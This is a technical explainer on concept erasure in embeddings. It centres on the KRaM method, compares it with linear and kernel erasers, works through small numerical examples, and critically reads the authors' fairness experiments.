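# KRaM: erasing a concept from learned representations by kernelized rate-distortion maximization

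## What concept erasure asks for, and what linear methods leave behind

KRaM (Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximizer) is a method for removing one chosen piece of information from the vectors that a trained machine-learning model produces. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023). The model turns each input, such as a word, text or image, into a list of numbers called a representation, or embedding. Developers use embeddings because similar inputs have embeddings that are close together. But embeddings also encode properties that an application may have no legitimate reason to use, such as the gender of the person a biography describes. The literature calls a labelled property like this a concept. Concept erasure removes the concept from the representations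 while leaving the rest of their content in place.

Concept erasure starts with pairs (x, a), where x is a representation and a is its concept label. The label may be a category (religion), a number (age) or a vector of numbers. The task is to learn an erasure function f such that nobody can predict a from z = f(x), while z keeps as much of the other information in x as possible. Researchers call the approach post hoc because training changes only f, not the model that produced x. It suits developers who get embeddings through an interface and cannot retrain the model behind it.

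The downstream task is also not specified in advance. In their slides, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe a data distributor who removes nationality from a language model's embeddings before giving them to users whose applications are unknown. The concept labels are then the only supervision. This makes ordinary adversarial training hard to apply, because it relies on the loss from a main task to keep the representation useful while a second network pushes the concept out.

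Erasing the concept and preserving everything else in x are each trivial alone. An f that maps every input to the zero vector or returns random noise erases the concept perfectly, but it is useless because it also removes everything else in x. The identity map preserves everything, including the concept.

An organisation that trains a classifier to flag toxic online comments may want it to treat comments from different religious backgrounds equitably. It can erase religion from the text embeddings and train the classifier on the result, z. If z holds no information about religion, neither does any output computed from z alone. But if comments about one religion are more often toxic in the training data, part of what signals toxicity also signals religion, and f cannot keep all of it while erasing religion. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026)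 states more generally that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible once the concept is statistically entangled with the remaining content.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

To test an eraser, one trains a new model, called a probe or adversary, to predict a from z. Leakage is how much better the probe predicts a than a guess that ignores z. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of z plus a constant, so with two classes its boundary is a straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can have a curved boundary.

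Two nested circles, like those in scikit-learn's *Kernel PCA* tutorial, show the difference. Suppose one class lies on a ring of radius 1 and the other on a ring of radius 3, both centred on the origin. The two classes have the same mean, and no straight line separates them. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe, learns to give every point the same output. A probe that computes the distance from the origin and uses 2 as the cutoff classifies every point correctly. Neural networks can easily compute this distance, so a linear probe's failure to find a concept is weak evidence that a network couldn't recover it.

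### Three linear erasers

I will use one small example for all three methods. Class A has its mean at (1, 1) and class B at (−1, −1), with equal numbers of points in each. Within each class, the two coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The first coordinate separates the classes better, so the best linear classifier gives it four times the weight and scores each point by 4x₁ + x₂.

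*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP first trains a linear classifier to predict the concept. With two classes, this classifier is a weight vector w and a threshold. INLP then projects every representation x onto the nullspace of w, the set of vectors v with w·v = 0, by replacing x with x − w(w·x)/(w·w). The classifier now computes zero for every input. A newly trained classifier may still succeed because other directions can carry part of the same signal, so INLP trains another on the projected data, projects again, and repeats until no linear classifier beats guessing the majority class.

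In the example, the first round deletes the direction (4, 1). Along the remaining direction, (1, −4), the class means are still about 0.73 on either side of zero. A second round is therefore needed, and since the example has only two dimensions, that round leaves nothing.

INLP is wasteful here because the direction that predicts best need not be the direction whose removal does prediction the most harm. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, went after the most harmful removal directly with RLACE, or relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure. They set it up as a minimax game between a linear classifier with weights θ and a projection P that removes k dimensions:

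min over θ, max over P, of the total loss when θ·Px predicts a.

Updates to θ lower the loss and updates to P raise it. For linear regression the game has an exact solution, which removes the direction of covariance between x and the label. For classification Ravfogel and colleagues found no such formula. The set of projections is also hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE enlarges the set to include all such averages (hence the "relaxed" in its name), alternates gradient steps on θ and P, and moves P back into the enlarged set after each step. The user chooses k, ideally the smallest value that works. In the example k = 1 is enough, because the best P removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves only the difference x₁ − x₂, which averages zero in both classes.

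LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, needs no search. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss function, if and only if every class has the same mean vector. They call this condition linear guardedness.

If all classes share a mean, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the average prediction (Jensen's inequality). For a linear predictor, the average prediction is the prediction at the class mean. When the class means are equal, this prediction is the same for every class, so always guessing it does at least as well as the original predictor. Conversely, if a constant guess is optimal under cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, then the gradient with respect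 to the weights must be zero, which happens only if the class means are equal.

So an eraser has to equalise the class means, and among affine maps that do so LEACE picks the one that moves the data least in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the overall mean and W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate. P projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula finds the label-related part of each point and subtracts it. For the two-class example it works out to

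r(x) = x − (1, 1) · (4x₁ + x₂)/5.

LEACE uses the best classifier's score to determine how far to shift each point, but shifts it along the line joining the class means. This moves both means to the origin. The average squared shift is 3.6, compared with 4.5 for the orthogonal projection that removes the direction (1, 1).

The guarantee is exact, but it covers only linear probes. The proof depends on a probe's average prediction being equal to its prediction at the average input, which fails for a nonlinear probe. In the rings example, the class means already coincide, so LEACE returns the data unchanged, and any probe that measures distance can still detect the concept.

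The restriction to convex losses also matters. Accuracy is not a convex loss, so a linear rule can beat guessing even on data that satisfy linear guardedness. If the two rings have equal numbers of points, the line x₁ = 1 has the whole inner ring on one side and about 39 percent of the outer ring on the other, which classifies about 70 percent of points correctly, compared with 50 percent for a blind guess. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AUROC, the chance that a random member of one class scores above a random member of the other. A linear score can have an AUROC above 0.5 even when the class means are equal. They add that the means are equal on the data used to fit the eraser, but not necessarily on new data.

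Linear erasure can also fail within subgroups. Two religious groups can have equal mean embeddings over all comments but different means among the toxic ones. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that, after INLP, gender may be hidden across a dataset of many professions but still be detectable among the nurses. He and colleagues prove that when a binary task label and a binary concept are associated, no representation can be linearly guarded both overall and within each task class unless it loses its linear signal for the task.

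Belrose and colleagues deliberately limited their method to blocking linear probes. They conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe without ruining the representation is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, x could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to find what no practical algorithm can decode. Real embeddings may be far easier to handle, but the possibility is still a reason to look for evidence that a nonlinear eraser works and not to expect a proof.

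### Linear erasure in a kernel space

One way to extend linear methods is to apply them in a different space. A kernel κ(x, y) is a similarity function that equals the inner product Φ(x)·Φ(y) for some feature map Φ, often into far more dimensions. For example, a degree-2 polynomial kernel on two coordinates corresponds to features that include x₁² and x₂². The squared distance from the origin, x₁² + x₂², is a weighted sum of these features, so in the feature space a linear classifier can separate concentric rings and a linear eraser can remove that sum.

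*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (KCE; Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea by playing the RLACE game on Φ(x) instead of x. This works because the game uses the data only through inner products, which the kernel computes. The direct version takes on the order of N⁴ operations for N examples, so KCE replaces Φ with a shorter approximate feature vector (the Nyström method). The result is a projection in feature space, but users want vectors in the original space. KCE therefore trains a small network on x whose output, once mapped through Φ, should match the projected features.

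The protection covers probes that are linear in the chosen feature space, and it need not extend further. For example, suppose class A takes the values 1 and −1 equally often, while class B takes the value 0 three quarters of the time, and 2 and −2 one eighth of the time each. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so the averages of x and x² agree across classes, and under a degree-2 kernel there is nothing left to erase. Yet the rule "|x| = 1" identifies class A without error, and a linear classifier with a degree-4 kernel can do the same using x⁴ − 4x². Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, raise the general objection that linear erasure in a feature space leaves the concept open to probes that are nonlinear in that space.

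Even with a Gaussian kernel, KCE can leave the concept recoverable. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) explains that two classes have equal means in this kernel's feature space only if their whole distributions coincide. If an eraser's outputs met that condition, no probe could recover the concept from them. But KCE equalises the means of projected features, which are not the features of any actual vector, because every Gaussian feature vector has length 1 and removing a component shortens it. The network that maps back to the original space can therefore only approximate its target, and the approximation error can make the concept recoverable again.

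In their experiments with gender, Ravfogel and colleagues mostly blocked a probe that used the same kernel as the eraser. Probes still recovered gender when they used a different kernel, the same kind of kernel with different settings, or a network with one hidden layer. The conference version of the paper, *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*, reports that no single kernel space held all the gender information.

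### The gap KRaM addressed

Nonlinear probes were thus one open problem in 2023, and concepts that are not categories were the other. Some linear erasers could already handle non-categorical labels. INLP extends to regression, RLACE has an exact solution for regression, and LEACE covers continuous labels if the loss is squared error. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore overstate the limitation when they describe earlier erasers as confined to categorical labels. But there was no nonlinear eraser for such concepts, since KCE and FaRM, an earlier nonlinear eraser by two of KRaM's authors, both work with classes.

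A user could always divide a continuous concept into bands, but grouping age by decade treats 29 and 30 as different and 30 and 39 as the same. KRaM instead uses a table of similarities between labels, which a user can fill in for categories, numbers or vectors. Its f is a neural network rather than a projection, and the method has no theorem comparable to LEACE's. Simai and colleagues place KRaM among the nonlinear methods that erase more than linear ones in practice but offer only limited guarantees that the concept is gone rather than harder to find.

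## Training a KRaM eraser, step by step

KRaM trains its erasure function f to maximise the volume each class occupies while keeping the total volume of the representations constant, as Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe in their slides. A label is easy to predict when examples that share it lie close together. If every class instead fills about as much of the space as the whole dataset does, the classes should overlap. Training a network this way requires a formula for volume that works in hundreds of dimensions.

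### The rate and the kernelized rate

The formula comes from lossy compression. Stack the n erased vectors, each with d coordinates, as the rows of a matrix Z. The rate R(Z) is the number of bits per vector that it takes to record them with an error of about ε. For vectors from a normal distribution with mean zero, it is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/nε²) ZZᵀ).

I is the identity matrix, and ZZᵀ is the n × n table of inner products between examples. Replacing ZZᵀ with the smaller d × d matrix ZᵀZ gives the same determinant. Dividing ZᵀZ by n gives the matrix of second moments, which holds the average product of every pair of coordinates. If the eigenvalues of this matrix are s₁, …, s_d, then R(Z) is the sum of ½ log₂(1 + d·sᵢ/ε²) over all d directions. A direction in which the vectors barely extend adds almost nothing to this sum. Real embeddings need not be normally distributed, and Basu Roy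 Chowdhury and colleagues use the rate only as a proxy for volume.

The kernelized rate brings in the concept:

R(Z|K) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/nε²) ZZᵀ∘K).

K is another n × n table, whose entry K_ij is the similarity between the labels of examples i and j. The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. K_ij is close to 0 when two labels are unlike, so multiplying by K nearly removes the inner products of those pairs and keeps those of pairs with similar labels. For vectors of fixed length, the determinant is largest when the entries off the diagonal are zero. Raising R(Z|K) therefore pushes examples with similar labels towards right angles to each other and puts little or no such pressure on the other pairs.

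### The training procedure

Training starts from frozen representations x and their labels. The user computes b = R(X), the rate of the original data, and builds K.

For a categorical concept, K_ij is 1 if the two labels are equal and 0 otherwise. For numbers and vectors, the authors use a Gaussian kernel, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as two labels move apart. In the form exp(−distance²/σ²) with a width σ of 10 years, ages 29 and 30 have a similarity of 0.99, and ages 30 and 39 have 0.44. The artificial break at the decade is gone. (The paper's appendix prints the kernel without the square on the distance, which is the usual form of a Laplace kernel, so anyone reproducing a result should check the code.)

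For religion in online comments, each label is a vector of six scores, one per category, and the authors combined the kernel with cosine distance. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors, not their lengths, so two comments that score 0.2 and 1.0 for the same religion and zero for the rest count as having identical labels.

A user's own similarity table must be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. Otherwise the determinant can be negative, which leaves its logarithm undefined. Some natural-looking rules can fail this requirement, such as counting two ages as similar (1) if they are at most five years apart and dissimilar (0) if not. For ages 25, 30 and 35, the table has an eigenvalue of 1 − √2, about −0.41. The equal-or-not kernel and the Gaussian kernel on ordinary distances are always positive semidefinite.

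The erasure function f is a network with several layers and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. A layer normalization step at the end gives every output vector the same length. Without it, the network could raise the rate by making its outputs longer. Multiplying every vector by 10 adds up to 3.3 bits per dimension but leaves the concept just as easy to predict. Long vectors would also have more influence than short ones. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, also attribute the normalization to the rate's sensitivity to scale. Because of this sensitivity, b is a sensible target for R(Z) only if X and Z are on comparable scales.

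Gradient steps then adjust the weights of f to maximise

R(Z|K) − λ|R(Z) − b|.

The first term spreads out examples with similar labels. The second penalises any change in total volume, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues started from the strict constraint R(Z) = b, but found that enforcing it made it harder to increase R(Z|K). Erasure only needs the volume to stay roughly constant, so they used a penalty instead.

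Once training ends, K has done its job. The network takes x alone, so it can also process new examples whose labels nobody knows.

### Four points in two dimensions

A small example with n = 4, d = 2 and ε² = 0.5 shows why the penalty has this form. These values make d/(nε²) = 1, and every vector has length 1. In the original data, both points in class A are at (1, 0) and both points in class B are at (0, 1), which gives b = 1.585.

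| Arrangement | Class A | Class B | R(Z\|K) | R(Z) | R(Z\|K) − R(Z) | KRaM objective, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 1) | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Mixed | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 | 1.585 | 0.415 | 2 |
| Collapsed | (1, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 0), (1, 0) | 1.585 | 1.161 | 0.424 | 1.161 |

In the mixed arrangement, ZᵀZ is diagonal with entries 2 and 2. Adding the identity gives a determinant of 3 × 3 = 9, and half of log₂ 9 is 1.585. For the kernelized rate, K removes all cross-class pairs, so the determinant splits into one factor per class. Each class contributes 2 × 2 = 4, so the determinant is 16, and half of log₂ 16 is 2.

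A user would want the mixed arrangement, because each class occupies the same two positions and the data still vary. The collapsed arrangement also hides the concept, but it destroys all other information. Yet an objective that subtracts the total volume, R(Z|K) − R(Z), scores the collapsed arrangement higher, at 0.424 against 0.415. KRaM's penalty lowers the collapsed arrangement's score for its lost volume, and the mixed arrangement scores higher for any positive λ.

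Dropping the volume term causes a different problem when there are spare dimensions. With d = 4 and ε² = 1, d/nε² is still 1. If class A lies on the first two coordinate axes and class B on the other two, R(Z|K) is again 2, as high as for the mixed arrangement, even though the sum of the first two coordinates now identifies the class without error. But R(Z) has grown to 2, so KRaM deducts 0.415λ. This tie in R(Z|K) requires classes with fewer points than dimensions. When every class has at least d points, R(Z|K) alone is highest when each class extends equally in all directions, and the penalty then limits how far training inflates directions in which x hardly varied.

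Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tracked both rates during training on synthetic data with 100 dimensions and a continuous concept. R(Z) rose when they maximised R(Z|K) alone, but fell sharply when they maximised R(Z|K) − R(Z). With the penalty, R(Z) stayed close to b, and R(Z|K) rose about as high as it had without a constraint.

### What KRaM took from FaRM

The rate entered machine learning as a tool for making classes easier to tell apart. *Sustaining Fairness via Incremental Learning* (2022) describes this earlier objective, MCR², which expands the dataset as a whole and compresses each class. FaRM (Fairness-aware Rate Maximization) turned the second half around. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, computed a separate rate for each class and added these up, weighting each by the class's share of the data:

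Rᶜ(Z) = Σⱼ (nⱼ/2n) log₂ det(I + (d/nⱼε²) ZⱼᵀZⱼ).

Zⱼ holds the nⱼ vectors of class j. Without a downstream task, FaRM maximised Rᶜ + R, expanding the classes and the whole space together. With one, it added the task's loss and used Rᶜ − R, because the loss kept the space from collapsing. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi also tried Rᶜ − R without a task, to remove gender from GloVe, a set of 300-dimensional word embeddings. A nonlinear probe then identified gender only 49.8 percent of the time, but the matrix of embeddings had shrunk to rank 2, the same kind of collapse as in the four-point example. Under Rᶜ + R its rank was 247.

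With an equal-or-not kernel, KRaM's first term is almost the same as FaRM's:

R(Z|K) = Σⱼ ½ log₂ det(I + (d/nε²) ZⱼᵀZⱼ).

The only difference is that KRaM does not adjust for class size. For categories, then, the main change is that KRaM holds total volume steady, whereas FaRM rewards it. In the four-dimensional example, FaRM's objective is higher for the separated classes (3.585) than for the mixed ones (3.170).

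The kernel matters for concepts that are not categories, because they give FaRM no classes to sum over. With a Gaussian kernel, the determinant no longer splits into small factors, so the computation requires the full n × n matrix.

Neither method has a rule for choosing the network. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi found by trial that four layers were enough for GloVe and for a set of biographies, but that a set of tweets needed seven.

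### Why the objective cannot guarantee erasure

Reversing the signs of class B in the mixed arrangement puts A's points at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and B's at (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The rates are still 2 and 1.585, the best score KRaM's objective allows, but the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 separates the classes perfectly.

This happens because, with an equal-or-not kernel, the objective depends on each class only through its size and its second moments. Second moments are averages of products of coordinates, and flipping the sign of every coordinate leaves those products unchanged. The objective therefore doesn't capture the large gap between the two class means, (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5).

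What the objective does encourage is equal second moments. Let two classes of equal size have second-moment matrices S_A and S_B. Then

R(Z|K) = ½ [log₂ det(I + (d/2ε²)S_A) + log₂ det(I + (d/2ε²)S_B)],

while R(Z) depends only on the average of S_A and S_B. The logarithm of the determinant is a concave function, so the average of its values at two matrices is never more than its value at their average. For any given average, and hence any given R(Z), the kernelized rate is therefore highest when S_A = S_B. If the classes differ in size, even this can fail slightly: because KRaM does not adjust for class size, its best arrangement can leave a small difference between the second moments. FaRM's weights avoid that.

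A Gaussian kernel does not solve this problem. Reversing the sign of a single vector flips the signs of one row and the matching column of ZZᵀ∘K, which leaves the determinant unchanged. Reversing the vectors of everyone over 40 would therefore change neither rate, but it would make age partly readable from the sign.

KRaM therefore cannot guarantee erasure, not even the linear erasure that LEACE guarantees. But trained networks may never get near such arrangements, because the network has to compute z from x without being told the label, and gradient training moves in small steps from its starting point. Only probes can show how much information about the concept a given eraser leaves in z. Two later methods aim for stronger conditions. Pont and Garth explain that LEOPARD tries to make whole class distributions coincide, and that Obliviator tries to make z statistically independent of the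 concept.

### Bounds on the kernelized rate

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues do prove a result about the objective itself, which they call Lemma 1. For vectors of length 1 and a positive semidefinite K with ones on its diagonal,

R(Z) ≤ R(Z|K) ≤ (n/2) log₂(1 + d/nε²).

Because of the upper bound, training cannot raise the objective without limit. The bound holds because the diagonal entries of ZZᵀ∘K are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to n. With that sum fixed, the product of the terms 1 + (d/nε²)·eigenvalue is largest when all the terms are equal. In the four-point example the bound is exactly 2, and the mixed arrangement reaches it.

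The lower bound is correct, but the published proof has a gap. It first shows that det(ZZᵀ∘K) ≥ det(ZZᵀ), which compares two products of eigenvalues. It then adds one to every (rescaled) eigenvalue on both sides and keeps the inequality sign, which is not valid in general. For example, 5, 0.5 and 0.5 have the same sum as 3, 3 and 0 and a larger product, but adding one to each number changes the products to 13.5 and 16, which reverses the order. Also, when there are more examples than dimensions, as is usual, det(ZZᵀ) is zero, so the first inequality is trivial.

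The repair is to add the identity before comparing determinants. Write c for d/nε². Because K has ones on its diagonal, multiplying the identity by K entry by entry leaves it unchanged, so

I + c ZZᵀ∘K = (I + c ZZᵀ)∘K.

Oppenheim's inequality (*Oppenheim–Schur inequalities for causal products*, 2026) states that, for positive semidefinite A and B, det(A∘B) is at least det(A) times the product of B's diagonal entries. With A = I + c ZZᵀ and B = K, that product is 1, so the determinant in R(Z|K) is at least the one in R(Z). Taking logarithms gives the bound.

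The paper also cites the lemma to support its claim that total volume expands when training maximises R(Z|K) alone, but the lemma does not imply this. A higher R(Z|K) allows a higher R(Z) without guaranteeing it. In the four-point example, R(Z|K) rises from 1.585 to 2 while R(Z) stays the same. The evidence for the claim comes from the training curves.

### Setting λ, the volume target and the kernel

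The authors chose λ and the kernel width σ by grid search on a development set, and they varied the main settings one at a time. They tracked lost information with the alignment score A_k, the average share of a point's k nearest neighbours that stay the same after erasure.

For gender in GloVe, a larger λ made erasure worse, raising the probe's accuracy. This is expected, because a heavier penalty puts more weight on preserving total volume and less on spreading out the classes. Alignment hardly changed, apart from a small drop at the highest values of λ. A large λ therefore doesn't recover lost information, because it preserves the total volume of the representations, which can stay the same even when points swap positions.

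The volume target had a clearer effect. In experiments that replaced b with a multiple rb, alignment and gender accuracy both rose with r. A larger target keeps more of the original neighbourhoods but also more of the concept, so r is more useful than λ for trading neighbourhood preservation against erasure.

On the synthetic data with a continuous concept, the probe's error rose and then fell as σ increased, so erasure was best at a middle width. Lemma 1 helps to explain why. The network can't learn from the labels at either extreme of σ. If σ is very large, the kernel treats all labels as alike, so K is close to a matrix of ones. R(Z|K) then equals R(Z), which the penalty already holds near b. If σ is very small, K is close to the identity, and R(Z|K) is at its upper bound whatever the network does.

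The shape of the kernel seems to matter less. On the same data, the probe's mean squared error rose from 0.006 before erasure to 0.109 with a Gaussian kernel, 0.092 with a Cauchy kernel and 0.083 with a Laplace kernel, while alignment stayed between 0.63 and 0.68. These numbers are weak evidence for the authors' claim that the Gaussian kernel is the best of the three. The concept is uniform between 0 and 1, so always guessing 0.5 gives an expected error of 1/12, or about 0.083, and all three kernels raised the probe's error to roughly that level or higher. The authors also kept the other settings fixed instead of tuning them for each kernel.

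## Checking the result: the authors' measurements and how to read them

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues checked whether a probe could still predict the concept after erasure, whether the concept still influenced a downstream classifier, and how much other information survived. Their probe was scikit-learn's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network. They report its accuracy for categorical concepts, its mean squared error for continuous ones, and a separate error for each coordinate of vector-valued ones. Good erasure should lower the accuracy or raise the error. In most experiments they also ran the probe on random vectors for comparison.

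### Effects on a downstream classifier

For a concept with two values, a and ā, the authors measured demographic parity (DP):

DP = Σ_y |p(ŷ = y | a) − p(ŷ = y | ā)|.

Here ŷ is the classifier's prediction. The sum runs over all possible predictions, so when there are two, it counts the same gap twice. If a classifier labels 60 percent of one group's tweets happy and 47 percent of the other's, DP is 0.13 + 0.13 = 0.26. Many other authors report only the 0.13, so DP values from different papers may differ by a factor of two for the same gap.

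A continuous concept has no two groups to compare, so the authors used a generalised version:

ΔGDP = ∫ |m(a) − m_avg| p(a) da.

m(a) is the average prediction for inputs with concept value a, and m_avg is the average over all inputs. Suppose a model predicts 0.1 for everyone below the median age and 0.3 for everyone above it. The overall average is 0.2, and ΔGDP is 0.1.

A classifier that gives everyone the same answer scores zero on both measures, so a low score means little unless the classifier also predicts well. The authors warn that concept erasure does not guarantee fairness.

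### The alignment score

Where there was no downstream task, the authors measured retained information with the alignment score A_k. They set k to n/2, where n is the number of vectors, so the score measures how much the half of the dataset nearest to each vector stays the same after erasure. Two unrelated halves share half their members on average, so random vectors score about 0.5. A score of 0.65 is therefore only 30 percent of the way from random (0.5) to unchanged (1).

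The expected score of random vectors is k/n, but a score can be lower. The paper and the poster by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give k/n as the lowest possible score, but the proof covers only the expected value. For example, if four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11 and the middle two swap places, every point gets a new nearest neighbour. With k = 1, A_k is then 0, although k/n is 0.25.

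The authors chose k = 0.5n based on a simulation in which they drew random 100-dimensional vectors, labelled them with a random function and deleted one direction after another. A_k fell with the accuracy of a classifier for the labels, and the correlation between the two was 0.994. For KSG, an established estimator of mutual information, the correlation was 0.965. But the simulation used only linear projections, each of which destroys information. A nonlinear eraser, or even a linear map that stretches the space, can change which vectors are neighbours without losing information. For example, multiplying one coordinate by 1,000 is reversible, but afterwards the distances between vectors depend almost entirely on that coordinate.

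A_k can also miss damage. In a set of 20,000 vectors, it compares lists of 10,000 neighbours, so an eraser could scramble the ten nearest neighbours, which matter most for search, without changing A_k much. For word embeddings, the authors also used a more direct test, WordSim-353, which compares the similarity of word vectors with human ratings of word pairs. KRaM lowered the WordSim-353 score from 0.70 to 0.48.

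### Race in tweets and gender in word embeddings

DIAL is a dataset of tweets, each with a sentiment label (happy or sad) and a race label, which records whether the tweet is in African-American or Standard American English. The authors erased race from embeddings made by BERT, a language model, and then trained a sentiment classifier on the modified embeddings.

In the second experiment, the authors erased gender from GloVe word embeddings. They derived the labels from the embeddings themselves, by computing a gender direction from pairs of gendered words and selecting the words furthest towards either end, along with neutral ones. This explains why the probe was 100 percent accurate before erasure.

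| Method | DIAL: race accuracy (%) | DIAL: sentiment accuracy (%) | DIAL: DP | GloVe: gender accuracy (%) | GloVe: A_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.7 | 75.5 | 0.26 | 100.0 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors | 50.5 | 50.8 | 0.01 | 50.2 | 0.50 |
| INLP | 69.5 | 75.1 | 0.16 | 86.3 | 0.85 |
| RLACE | 82.1 | 75.5 | 0.18 | 95.5 | 0.93 |
| KCE | 80.1 | 75.0 | 0.12 | 63.5 | 0.62 |
| FaRM | 54.2 | 74.8 | 0.09 | 53.9 | 0.65 |
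| KRaM, linear f | 67.5 | 75.4 | 0.18 | 67.0 | 0.73 |
| KRaM | 54.0 | 72.4 | 0.08 | 52.6 | 0.65 |

The probe performed close to chance on both datasets after KRaM or FaRM, but it still recovered much of the concept after the linear methods, as expected, because INLP and RLACE aim only to block linear probes. When KRaM used a linear f with the same objective, the probe still identified gender 67 percent of the time, so KRaM's erasure depends heavily on the nonlinear network.

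KRaM outperforms FaRM by only 0.2 points for race and 1.3 points for gender, and the authors give no error bars. The sentiment classifier scored 24.7 points higher with the original embeddings than with random vectors. FaRM preserved 97 percent of this advantage, while KRaM preserved 87 percent. These results are no reason to prefer KRaM for a categorical concept like this one. The baselines did not include LEACE, which appeared in the same year.

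KRaM compared well with methods that estimate mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. One of them, KNIFE, lowered gender accuracy on GloVe to 50.2 percent, but A_k fell to 0.53 and the WordSim-353 score to 0.10. Another, CCL, lowered race accuracy on DIAL to 52.6 percent, but sentiment accuracy fell to 50.7 percent, no better than with random vectors.

The authors also tested KRaM on two image datasets but do not report results for other erasers. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, accuracy at predicting whether a person wore makeup fell from 85.7 to 69.6 percent. They do not give the share of faces with makeup, so it is unclear how much of the remaining accuracy is leakage. DP for an attractiveness classifier fell from 0.94 to 0.54, which still leaves a gap of 27 percentage points between people with and without makeup.

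In Colored MNIST, the background colour of a handwritten digit strongly predicts the digit in the training images but not in the test images. Erasing colour raised digit accuracy on the test images from 79.9 to 87.1 percent, because the classifier could no longer use colour to predict the digit.

### Continuous concepts and the error of a blind guess

KRaM's distinct contribution is erasing concepts that are not categorical. The authors tested continuous concepts on a synthetic dataset and on UCI Crimes, which describes 1,994 US communities by 128 attributes. In UCI Crimes, the concept to erase was the African-American share of the population, and the downstream task was predicting the violent crime rate. For these continuous concepts, the authors gave the baselines binned labels.

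| Method | Synthetic: concept error | UCI: concept error | UCI: crime error | UCI: ΔGDP | UCI: A_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.058 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors | 0.174 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.006 | 0.50 |
| INLP | 0.084 | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.90 |
| RLACE | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.051 | 0.81 |
| FaRM | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.62 |
| KRaM, linear f | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.067 | 0.022 | 0.69 |
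| KRaM | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.069 | 0.001 | 0.59 |

In the synthetic dataset, the concept a is uniform between 0 and 1, so always guessing 0.5 gives an error of about 0.083 without any information about a. INLP and the linear version of KRaM are already at that level. KRaM has the highest error, 0.109, but this does not support the authors' conclusion that it prevents leakage best, because an error above 0.083 shows that the probe did worse than a blind guess, not that less information leaked.

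A probe can do worse than guessing when it overfits, meaning it learns accidental patterns in its training examples that do not hold for new ones. In the extreme case, it would give each new example the label of an unrelated training example. Its expected squared error would then be that between two independent uniform numbers, which is 1/6, or about 0.167, close to the 0.174 for random vectors. KRaM's error of 0.109 lies between that of a blind guess and this extreme. It could come from overfitting alone or from overfitting on top of a weak remaining signal, and we cannot tell which from only the error.

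Nor does INLP's 0.084 prove that the concept is gone. To make a synthetic vector, the authors drew a and then drew 100 independent coordinates from a normal distribution with mean a and variance a. The concept therefore shows up both in the average coordinate and in the spread. Suppose a linear eraser removes the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which carries the average. What remains has 99 dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance a, so

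â = ‖z‖² / 99

is an estimate of a that is right on average. Its expected squared error is 2a²/99 for a given a. The average of a² is 1/3, so the overall error is 2/297, or about 0.007. The probe's error on the original data was 0.006.

INLP's A_k of 0.85 on this dataset suggests that it removed only a few directions. If so, squared length still predicts the concept almost perfectly, and the MLP failed to learn this relationship. A neural network can approximate squared length, but training may not find that solution. A probe error at the level of a blind guess therefore shows only that this probe, trained this way, failed to recover the concept, and a different probe may do far better.

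Squared length would not work on KRaM's output, because layer normalization gives every vector the same length. Layer normalization alone could solve the synthetic task. It subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Applied directly to the synthetic vectors, it cancels a from both the mean and the spread, so the result is statistically independent of a. This makes the dataset an easy test for KRaM, since the network before the last layer doesn't need to learn anything.

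The alignment scores on this dataset are also hard to interpret. The expected squared distance between two original vectors with concept values a and b is 100[(a − b)² + a + b], so the concept largely determines which vectors are neighbours. Removing the average leaves a squared distance of about 99(a + b), which still depends on the concept. INLP's high A_k therefore partly reflects information it should have erased. By a rough calculation, layer normalization alone would score only about 0.6 despite erasing the concept perfectly, while KRaM scored 0.67.

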